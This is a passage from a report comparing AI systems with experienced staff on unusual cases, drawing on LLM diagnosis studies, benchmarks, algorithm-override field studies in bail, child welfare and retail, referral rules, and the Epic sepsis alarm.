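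Yu's team then gave five cases each to 28 physicians, seven at each of four levels: doctors who had recently finished their residency, attendings from other specialties, attendings in haematology, and consultant haematologists. They diagnosed each patient first on their own, then after seeing the model's ten suggestions, and finally after reading its reasoning.

On the first attempt, both groups of haematologists did significantly better than the other two groups. Few studies test so directly whether experience helps with rare cases. Experience helped here, but it had to be in the relevant specialty, since attendings from other specialties also did worse than the haematologists. After seeing the suggestions, the two weaker groups improved, and the four groups no longer differed significantly. The haematologists did not measurably improve, though a study with seven people in each group could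 easily miss a small gain.

Some physicians did worse when the model's list lacked the right disease, and reading its reasoning did not protect them. Yu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failing to improve were about 46 times higher in these cases, though a list without the right disease could hardly have helped anyone. The estimate is also hard to interpret because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to almost 5,900, and it groups doctors who merely kept their first answer with doctors who abandoned a better one.

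An orthopaedic study found larger gains, including among senior doctors. For *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote one short case for each of 40 rare diseases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT-5.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each diagnosed 36 of the 40 correctly. The researchers also gave the cases to 42 orthopaedic physicians, first without help and then with Claude's suggestions.

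| | Alone | With Claude's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 27 intermediate physicians | 42.2% | 68.8% |
| 15 senior physicians | 58.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | |

On these cases, senior physicians did outscore their juniors, by about 16 percentage points. But the model outscored the senior physicians by 31 points, so the objection's comparison of the model to junior staff is wrong here. Even with the model's help, the senior physicians scored lower than the model did alone, so they must have rejected some of its correct suggestions.

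Li's team used recorded cases, each presented as a clean summary that included the main symptoms. The diseases came from an official Chinese catalogue that includes only those with clear diagnostic protocols. Some were neurological or genetic, and a senior orthopaedic surgeon might in practice send such a patient to another department. None of the physicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 1,680 pairs of answers. That is reassuring, but the model was wrong on only four cases, so the physicians had few chances to be misled. They also saw the same cases twice in one day.

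### Where the models do worse

Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, gave four models 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. Accuracy on the lung disease stayed between 82% and 93%. On the rare disease, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 32% to 71% after it received further test results, and Doubao 1.5's rose from 36% to 79%.

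A poor first guess at a rare disease is not necessarily a fault, because a good doctor also suspects the common disease first and is usually right. It matters more whether the diagnosis changes when the test results come in, and the two better models often revised theirs. When models still got the rare disease wrong, they had often ignored a negative result that ruled out their leading diagnosis. The study used only one disease of each kind, so the gap could reflect something other than rarity, such as the number of organs involved.

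Patients whom ordinary specialists have already failed to diagnose are a much harder group. Nguyen's team tested its own system, liteOdyssey, on 515 of them from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for unsolved cases. The system ranked the right disease first for 20.4% of these patients, compared with 59.3% of 1,243 cases from public collections. Physicians who graded a sample of the answers put the share of patients given the exact diagnosis higher, at an estimated 31.8%.

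The network's experts eventually diagnosed all of these patients, but they might not do so in a fair comparison with liteOdyssey, because the researchers included only patients the network had diagnosed. The experts could also examine patients and order tests, while liteOdyssey worked from a description of each patient's features. Even so, a system that decided such cases alone would be wrong about most of them, and these are the patients for whom a hospital most needs its senior staff.

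Extra training on past cases can make a model less accurate on unfamiliar ones. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) reports that further training on solved examples, a common method, improved results on patients like those in the examples but often reduced accuracy on groups from elsewhere, including a set of rare-disease patients. The paper attributes this to the models having memorised links between particular diseases and symptoms. A bank that trains a model on its own files may likewise raise the model's average accuracy but lower its accuracy on applicants unlike past customers.

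### Know-how that nobody has written down

Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, contain almost no unrecorded cases, because adding a case means writing down its facts and the right answer. Such cases would also interest few people, as a boatyard's payment habits would interest only its bank. The test's makers would have to find the two or three people who know the answer, and nobody else could check it.

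It would be fairer to test an AI system on senior staff's knowledge of edge cases by letting it question staff and recording whether it asks the useful question. A conventional exam would be the wrong test because it would only show whether the system had access to the relevant fact.

Unrecorded methods are easier to study than unrecorded facts, because an expert can try to write down how she works. Nguyen's team started with a written version of an expert's procedure for diagnosing rare diseases and had a language model, GPT-5.4, follow it on 50 cases. A second model looked for where the reasoning had gone wrong and proposed changes, and clinicians decided which to accept. After 42 rounds and 17 accepted changes, the resulting document sets out what evidence a model should look for, how it should weigh conflicting findings and when it should reopen a question.

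They then tested it on 150 cases of diseases that they could not match to Orphanet, a large catalogue of rare diseases. These cases stood in for recently described or poorly indexed conditions.

| What GPT-5.4 had to work with | Right disease listed first |
|---|---|
| The patient's features | 6.0% |
| The features and a better prompt | 4.7% |
| The same, with access to medical databases | 30.7% |
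| The full system, with the expert procedure | 60.7% |

The last step added 30 percentage points, even though the model could already search the databases. The full system also had some specialised tools, so the written procedure does not account for the whole gain. But the result suggests that part of what experienced diagnosticians know is a method they can pass on, much as researchers built a training programme from the signs of infection that the neonatal nurses used but had not put into words. The procedure also worked for diseases that were not used in writing it.

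liteOdyssey helped far less with the hardest patients. On cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, it beat the same model without the procedure or tools by only 3.7 points, even after the researchers had adapted the procedure using 50 of the network's cases. Perhaps experts have more trouble explaining how they solve such cases. Or the written descriptions may have lacked the facts needed for a diagnosis, in which case no procedure could have found it.

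### Familiar questions with a fact changed

In Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg, one fact overturned the usual prediction. Researchers have built medical questions on the same principle to test whether models keep using a familiar solution after it has stopped being the right one, a tendency psychologists call the Einstellung effect. Such a question might describe a man with the crushing chest pain of a heart attack and offer aspirin as an option, but mention in his history that aspirin once stopped his breathing.

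On one such set of questions, mARC-QA, models including OpenAI's o1 at first did badly compared with physicians and were more confident than their accuracy justified. By January 2026, the strongest reasoning models had reached human-level scores, and the top five correctly answered between 55% and 70% of the questions that physicians most often missed. Physicians do badly on those questions by definition, so this does not show that the models are better overall. But it suggests that models and physicians tend to make different mistakes, which would make each more useful as a check on the other.

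*MedEinst*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, tests models on 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. In each pair, one case is ordinary and the other contains altered evidence that makes a different diagnosis correct. The paper measures how often a model gets the altered case wrong after getting the ordinary one right. Leading models did well on the ordinary cases but misdiagnosed many of the altered ones. Some of these errors may reflect poor knowledge of the disease in the altered case rather than a habit of giving the usual diagnosis.

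In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, researchers replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "none of the other answers". A model that works out the answer should choose the new option, while one that relies on recognising familiar wording may pick the closest remaining option. The models scored lower on the changed questions, although those designed to reason at length generally had smaller drops. People also find questions of this kind harder, and the format is artificial because clinicians are not given a list of options when they treat patients.

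All these tests include the decisive fact in the question, in plain words. A model that passes them can use such a fact when given it, but an organisation's records often leave it out. The tests also contain far more traps than real work does. A model trained only to spot traps might see exceptions where there are none, as Meehl's clinicians did. Paired cases guard against this, because such a model would start getting the ordinary cases wrong.

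### Games without instructions

A test of unprecedented cases has to present something new to everyone who takes it. ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, does this with small puzzles that resemble video games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all the games without special training. The score also depends on how many moves a player needs, so long trial and error earns little credit.

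The foundation's results for the best models rose very quickly in 2026.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

These results are evidence against the claim that AI systems can only repeat what they have read. The September figure of 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which used memory-management features designed by its developer, OpenAI. The foundation uses the 62.7% figure for comparisons with other models. The 37-point difference matters to buyers because they deploy a model together with a harness, and a test of one combination may be a poor guide to another.

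Success at these games may not carry over to work, for several reasons. A player sees the effect of each move at once and can try something else, but a lender that misjudged its restaurant loans in the spring of 2020 could not go back and decide differently. The player also knows that the game is new, whereas an unusual loan file looks much like the others in the queue, and a system that treats it as ordinary will never start experimenting. Finally, each game has a fixed goal, while staff in an unprecedented situation often have to decide what to aim for. A bank facing the closures of 2020, for example, had to choose between protecting its capital and keeping good customers in business.

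The test also measures little of what senior staff gain from experience. If untrained people can solve every game, twenty years in a job shouldn't give anyone much of an advantage. A high score is therefore evidence that a system can learn something new by experiment, but not that it has the judgement of a senior banker. Learning by experiment may be useful for tasks like fixing software, where the system can run the program again after each attempt.

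### Noticing that a case is unusual

Referring edge cases to staff works only if the system can recognise them, as Klein thought human experts could. The simplest signal is the model's own confidence, but in older models it was almost useless for this.

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 medical exam questions, each worded three ways, and asked them to state how confident they were. The paper reports an average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers of 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points, although its table gives 5.9 for Llama-3-70B. A few models were slightly more confident when they were wrong.

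GPT-4o was right 74% of the time. Its average confidence was 64.4% on its right answers and 59.0% on its wrong ones, with a wide spread around both. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, an office that sent the least confident tenth of GPT-4o's answers to a person would catch about 13% of the errors, compared with 10% if it chose the answers at random.

This problem is harder to fix than overconfidence. If a model's stated confidence is 75% but it is right 46% of the time, as was roughly the case for one small model, a developer can scale the confidence down. No such adjustment helps if the model's confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. All 12 models are now old, and the questions were four-option exam questions, so newer systems may separate right from wrong answers better. An office would still need to check this on its own unusual cases.

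Relying on a confidence score also assumes that someone has asked the right question. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on three tasks. Every model answered at least 97% of questions correctly when recalling clinical guidelines. The models scored between 0.29 and 0.66 out of 1 when applying evidence to a patient whose problem was stated in the question, and between 0.18 and 0.45 when reading a real laboratory report without being told the problem. On the laboratory reports, they earned 77% of the marks for picking out the relevant information but only 16% of the marks for recommending what to do.

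These models included recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gap between knowing a rule and seeing that it applies has not disappeared. However, the marking was strict, because a model had to name a source for its rule to earn the marks for matching evidence to a patient. Many good doctors would not bother to do that. Longer answers also tended to score higher. Serious safety errors were rare. The test compares models with one another rather than with physicians.

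Staff often can't tell that a file is odd until they ask for something that isn't in it. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask for missing information. They gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in three rounds, from the first appointment to the choice of long-term treatment. In each round, a model read a short description and could request more information, one item at a time, before making its decision. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%.

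The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds, but only 26% in the last. Several requested one or two items and then answered without looking at genetic results that should have determined the treatment. Models that obtained more of the information scored higher, though better models may simply be better at both gathering information and answering. Early mistakes tended to persist. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete, only about a third were fully correct by the end, partly because the last round demanded a more precise diagnosis. Some models did recover well, and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of its eight early mistakes.

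These failures were hard to detect from the models' written reasoning. Among the 17 models that showed their full reasoning, 91% of the samples met a proposed standard for high-quality clinical reasoning. A senior doctor who checked a decision by reading the explanation might therefore not notice that the model had never requested a needed test.

Braitsch and colleagues note that inexperienced doctors make the same mistakes, such as settling on the first plausible answer and ending the search too soon. This similarity is some of the best support for comparing AI to a new hire, and it concerns how a system investigates a case rather than its medical knowledge. But the comparison rests on earlier research about doctors, since no junior or senior doctors attempted these 20 cases, and experienced doctors sometimes stop too early as well.

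An office can partly make up for this weakness by listing the documents a system must read before it decides. Such a list should work for genetic results, which every specialist knows to order. It would not have helped with the boatyard, because only someone who already suspected why the payments were late would think to ask.

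## Field records of staff overruling systems and of systems referring cases

A loan officer who knows why a boatyard pays late every spring can correct the system's mistake if the bank lets her override it. Overrides are useful evidence because they show which cases staff thought the system had got wrong. But they are hard to score because nobody sees what would have happened under the other decision, as with refused loans. Researchers have found ways around this problem in a bail court, a child-welfare hotline and a chain of car-parts stores.

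### Private information

The usual argument for allowing overrides is that staff have private information, meaning facts available to them but not to the algorithm. The broken leg in Meehl's example is private information if the formula has no variable for it, even if everyone knows about it.

Private information therefore includes more than the knowledge behind unrecorded cases. If a court report states that a defendant is homeless but the risk score does not include housing, that fact is private information even though it is written down. It would no longer be private if the system read the whole report, whereas the reason for the boatyard's late payments would stay private until the officer told someone.

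The case for override powers in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) is that a judge may need them when the data contain errors or when something unusual about the case makes the algorithm unreliable. But private information, which the judge has and the algorithm lacks, can also mislead. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, count a defendant's looks and whether the local football team won that week as private information.

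### Bail judges

Angelova and her co-authors studied bail judges, who decide whether to release people before trial, in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The law directed the judges to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again. For each defendant, the judges received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

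The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Comparing the judges' raw misconduct rates would be unfair, because a judge who releases only the safest defendants should see less misconduct.

Some of those low-scoring defendants had been in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved on release. They did this by comparing judges. The court assigned cases almost at random among judges working at the same time, so different judges saw similar defendants, and some released nearly all of them. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across the judges, then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct if everyone had been released. They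 repeated this for the defendants below each risk-score cut-off.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The paper also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same share of defendants at random, but that figure has a standard error of 14 points and could easily be much lower. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. The researchers could not reliably identify them individually, although performance in the first half of a judge's cases did predict performance in the second half. The *Review of Economic Studies* has since accepted the paper, and Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the accepted version.

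The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked much the same on paper. This supports the earlier point that an override rate is a poor guide to how well staff check a system. The judges seem to have differed in how they used private information. The researchers built a model that predicted judges' release decisions from the facts available to the algorithm, much as Goldberg had modelled his clinicians. Unlike most of those clinicians, the better judges beat the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the better judges had useful information that the model lacked.

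The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted to recent events, detaining more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The extra detentions brought no detectable fall in misconduct. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight than the weaker ones to mental health, drug use and money, and less to demographic factors such as race.

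These results favour human judgement less than the 10% figure might suggest. The judges usually decided from the written report, before a hearing of under five minutes, so much of the private information that helped the better ones was probably already on paper. The algorithm, a simple points system, could not use this information, but a language model could read it. The model might still weigh it less well than the better judges did, since models have had trouble with red herrings.

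The study provides less evidence about edge cases, because a judge could be right about every strange defendant and still do worse than the algorithm by overriding it on hundreds of ordinary ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also cautions that 62 judges is a small sample and calls the evidence about the better judges suggestive.

Overrides can also treat some groups worse than others. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a pretrial tool in Kentucky meant to reform bail. Judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap in releases. But in Virginia, judges' overrides protected some defendants from a tool that would have lengthened sentences for young people. Tools that predict reoffending usually count youth as a risk factor. Some of the Virginia overrides were probably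 made because judges saw youth as a reason for mercy, rather than because they could predict reoffending better.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether staff notice when a system is wrong. Call workers at the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on county records, that estimates the risk that the child will be removed from home or reported again. If the estimated risk of removal is high enough, investigation becomes the default and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

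Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores calculated with some of the history missing. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did. Their data cover 11,802 calls in which the worker had a choice. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct.

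The workers caught many of the scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When the true score should have made investigation the default, the displayed score made little difference to how often they investigated, even if it was more than 12 points too low. The investigations supported these choices. For displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

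Workers were less good at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls that the screen marked for default investigation, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Some of the mistakenly marked calls would have deserved an investigation anyway, since workers investigated about 45% of all calls, but the nine-point difference is modest. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites a study of sentencing errors in Maryland that found a different pattern. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but to follow ones that were mistakenly too lenient for violent offences.

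The hotline result is good evidence for keeping people involved when data may be faulty, but weaker evidence that they have knowledge the system lacks. The researchers judged the displayed score against the same tool's corrected score, and the workers could look up the correct records themselves, so in effect they were checking the tool's inputs. Software could do part of that job, for example by raising an alarm when a family with a long file suddenly shows no history. But nobody had thought to add such a check, and the workers did not need to know about the fault to work around it.

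De-Arteaga and her co-authors think it mattered that the workers had learned the job before the tool arrived and were used to reading the raw records. They ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. If not, the safeguard would weaken as the experienced workers left, even if the office kept the same staffing levels and rules.

### Buyers at a car-parts chain

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested staff overrides at an American retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software flagged slow-selling products for removal from particular stores, and its buyers could decide to keep them. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that the buyers rejected more than half of the software's choices. For 12 months the retailer followed the buyers' overrides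 in some stores and the software's recommendations in others chosen at random, across more than 30,000 products.

The overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall. They raised it by more than 23% for products that were new to the market, but lowered it for the mature and declining products that made up most of the stock. The software forecast demand partly from sales history, which a new product doesn't have, but the buyers could ask manufacturers' sales staff. Car dealers handle most repairs while a car is under warranty and get parts directly from the manufacturers, so the sales staff can see demand for a new part before an outside retailer can. Buyers told the researchers that they talked to suppliers about this all the time.

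This is some of the best field evidence for the value of unrecorded knowledge, because the retailer assigned stores at random and measured the result in money. The launch date also showed in advance which parts were too new for the system to have experience with. The company could therefore let buyers decide about new products and stop them from overriding the software on old ones, without having to judge each override. Edge cases in a loan office are rarely so easy to identify in advance. Decisions about stocking brake pads are much less serious than decisions about bail, but the same experimental design would work for any decision that a company makes at many branches.

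A later study at a car-parts retailer found a similar mixture. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, the researchers' article in FM magazine, reports that managers overrode 48% of a model's stocking recommendations in one product category. In 38% of all decisions they overrode the model when they probably should not have, which leaves about 10% in which they overrode it with good reason. In another 10% they failed to step in when they could have improved on the recommendation. They therefore caught about half of the mistakes they could have corrected, and made about four probably unwarranted changes for each mistake they caught.

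These managers also did better when sales history was short or demand was volatile, but they hardly concentrated their overrides in those cases. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one. If managers overrode half the recommendations for the older part, they would override about 52% for the new one.

Some overrides had little to do with knowledge. The managers often gave in to independent store owners who wanted to hold less stock, and the resulting decisions were worse. The business school IESE reports that most managers at the clothing chain Zara overrode a pricing tool more often when they had too many recommendations to check. Clearer feedback about the revenue they had earned led the managers who overrode the tool most to follow it more often.

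### Whether seniority predicts good overrides

Of the three main studies, only the one on bail judges directly tested the effect of experience, and it found no significant relationship between years of experience and performance relative to the algorithm. This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for acquiring skill, because a bail judge never learns how the people she detained would have behaved. But with only 62 judges and a noisy measure of each one's performance, the study could have missed a real effect of experience.

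Of the eight characteristics tested, only a previous career in the police predicted performance. Former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. Angelova and colleagues suggest that police work may train people to decide fast without considering alternatives. The result could also be a coincidence. If none of the eight characteristics had a real effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one looking significant at the usual 5% level would still be about one in three.

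The hotline study did not compare senior and junior staff, and Kesavan and Kushwaha summarise their results by the product's age, not the buyer's experience. A buyer with twenty years in the trade probably has more supplier contacts than a new one, though a newcomer who had just left a parts manufacturer might have better contacts.

More recent experiments comparing staff with different levels of experience come from medicine, and one is more encouraging about senior staff. The scores in the 2026 orthopaedic study described earlier imply that intermediate physicians rejected a correct suggestion from Claude in at least 21% of cases. Senior physicians rejected correct suggestions less often, since they were wrong in only about 17% of all cases. Their advantage may have come from knowing more about the diseases, and Claude made too few mistakes to show whether senior physicians were also better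 at rejecting bad advice.

### How referral works

To override a system, staff must look at every case or be ready to. With referral, the system hands them only the cases it should not decide alone.

1. The system reaches a provisional decision and estimates the chance that it is wrong.
2. It multiplies that chance by the cost of a mistake, which gives its expected loss.
3. It works out the expected loss if a person decides instead, and adds the cost of that person's time.
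4. If the system's expected loss is larger than this total, it refers the case.

If a mistake costs the same amount L whoever makes it, and the person's time costs c, the rule is to refer when

(system's chance of error) × L > (person's chance of error) × L + c.

Suppose the system has a 10% chance of being wrong about a loan, an officer has a 5% chance, and her time costs $150 per file. Referring a file to her reduces the expected loss by 5% of what a mistake would cost, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $3,000. The system should keep a file on which a mistake would cost $1,000 and refer one on which it would cost $20,000, even though it is equally likely to be wrong about both.

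Many offices would find it simpler to refer every case in which the system's confidence falls below a single threshold, say 90%. This works reasonably well if all mistakes are about equally serious and staff are better than the system at deciding the low-confidence cases. But staff may not be better at them. The outcome of some loans is close to a coin toss for anyone, and referring those to an officer takes up her time without improving the decision.

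De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two designs for choosing which cases a system should hand to a person. In "learning to defer", developers train the system to consider the person's accuracy as well as its own when deciding whether to hand over a case. The other design, for medical diagnosis, separates cases the software can settle from those that deserve a doctor's full attention. Its developers reported that the combination was more accurate than the software or doctors alone. Both designs need an estimate of how well people do on each type of case. For edge cases, there may be only a handful of past decisions to learn from, and the staff who made them may have left.

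A confidence threshold also misses any edge case that the system scores with high confidence. If the model gives a 98% probability that the boatyard is a bad risk, the file never reaches the officer who knows better. An office can reduce this danger by adding rules that apply regardless of the model's confidence, as the car-parts retailer could do with new products. It can also have staff decide a random sample of the high-confidence cases, which would at least show how many edge cases the threshold was missing.

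### Referring 500 of the 10,000 cases

In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the outcome depends heavily on which cases the system refers. Without referrals, the model got 40 of the 100 edge cases wrong, compared with 15 for the senior officer, but the model did better on routine cases. Suppose the model refers 500 cases to her and she decides them as accurately as before.

If 80 of the 500 cases the officer decides are edge cases, she gets 12 of those wrong and 12.6 of the 420 routine ones. The model gets 8 of the remaining 20 edge cases wrong and 94.8 of the other 9,480 routine ones. Together they make about 127 errors. If only 20 of the 500 are edge cases, they make about 144, which is more than the model made alone, because the officer is slightly worse than the model on the 480 routine cases she now decides.

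| | Total errors | Harm if an edge-case error is 50 times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 139 | 2,099 |
| 500 referred, including 80 edge cases | 127 | 1,107 |
| 500 referred, including 20 edge cases | 144 | 1,859 |
| Senior officer alone | 312 | 1,047 |

Referral reduces the number of errors only if at least 38 of the 500 referred cases are edge cases. Choosing the 500 at random would yield about 5 edge cases, so even the poor scheme in the table is four times better than chance. Older language models might not have done that well, because their stated confidence was almost as high when they were wrong as when they were right.

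When edge-case errors are very serious, even poor referral reduces harm. Having senior officers decide every case does the least harm, but this leaves out the cost of their time. At 2,000 decisions a year each, five officers would need a full year to decide all 10,000 cases, while the 500 cases sent to them under good referral would take one officer a quarter of a year. Compared with good referral, having senior officers decide everything avoids only about 60 more units of harm and requires 9,500 more decisions. If a routine error costs $1,000, that saves about $6 per extra decision. An officer would have to work very fast for this to be worthwhile, so good referral is the better choice in most offices that could achieve it.

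The officer's accuracy may also change. With good referral, about one file in six on her desk is an edge case instead of one in a hundred, and the experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a target less often when it appears more often. But a model might refer the edge cases that are hard for everyone, and she would then get fewer than 85% of them right. Referral could also make her too suspicious if she starts to assume that every file sent to her has something wrong with it.

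### Experiments that combine people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of experiments on people working with AI. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and it appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024 (MIT Sloan, 2024). It is now partly out of date, because the systems in these experiments are far weaker than current ones and few could have held a conversation about a case.

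On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The second difference was fairly small, at −0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g). For tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, the type closest to approving a loan, it was −0.27. Experiments in which people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but that could have been due to chance.

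People and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when the people were better to start with, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One research group found both patterns using the same set-up on different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

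People made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain why the bail judges who used private information well could add something while most of their colleagues could not. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average. The type of participant made no significant difference either, although the experiments included doctors, students and paid online workers.

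The average may not apply to senior staff, for two reasons. In tasks like identifying birds, the person and the system are given the same picture, so the experiment doesn't test the main argument for overrides, which is that staff have information the system lacks. Most of the items are also ordinary, so the average could hide a human advantage on unusual ones.

Later studies mostly agree that the relative strengths of the person and the system matter. The orthopaedic physicians, who had less information than the model, limited its performance, while the small-business loan officers added the most value when they had soft information that the system lacked. *Man and machine* reports that judges still often override algorithms, and that researchers are increasingly asking why.

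In most of this research, the AI and the person each make a complete decision, and the person then chooses between them. Only 3 of the experiments that Vaccaro's team collected divided the work between the AI and the person in advance. These showed an average gain of 0.22, but with so few results the true effect could also be a loss. The researchers at the car-parts chain proposed dividing the work this way, with buyers choosing which products to carry and the software deciding how many to send to each store.

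## Operating records of deployed systems in unusual conditions

To divide work in advance, as the researchers at the car-parts chain proposed, an organisation must know where its system will fail. Tests before launch give some idea, but testers cover only the conditions they think of. Records from use show what happened in conditions the testers missed. Two systems have unusually full records: a sepsis alarm used in American hospitals, which advises staff, and Waymo's driverless taxis, which make decisions themselves.

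### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so in 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds many hospitals' patient records, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. If the risk score passes a threshold, staff get an alert. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

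Sepsis prediction models are usually judged by their AUC, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model from three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) then tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Its AUC there was 0.63, according to the summary in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. The model flagged 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

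Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. In 1,000 stays, about 70 patients developed it, and the model flagged 23 of them and missed 47. It also flagged about 170 patients who did not have sepsis. About 12% of flagged patients therefore had sepsis, which means evaluating about 8 patients for each case found. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports 109 patients for each case, presumably because that figure counts repeated alerts and only sepsis that follows soon after an alert.

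Part of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's arose because they defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on her prescription may give her no new information.

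*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65, so Michigan was not an outlier. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. Those hospitals probably had the most to gain from a good alarm.

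### The first weeks of COVID-19

The data the model received changed suddenly in the spring of 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of hospital patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but the number of alerts a day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan turned off its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many.

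The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so the surge is not proof that it had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed an alert. But even a correct alert could be unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is viral.

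### The second version

These results no longer apply to hospitals that have replaced the model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems while the first version ran silently in the background. At each site, they set each model's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

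| | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Epic's figures | 0.76–0.83 | | |
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Version 1, four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% (set) | 7–14% |
| Version 2, Epic's figures | 0.83–0.86 | | |
| Version 2, four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (set) | 13–26% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and this time the results were consistent with the developer's figures. A hospital still has to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. The alerts may also have prompted some of the tests and prescriptions that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

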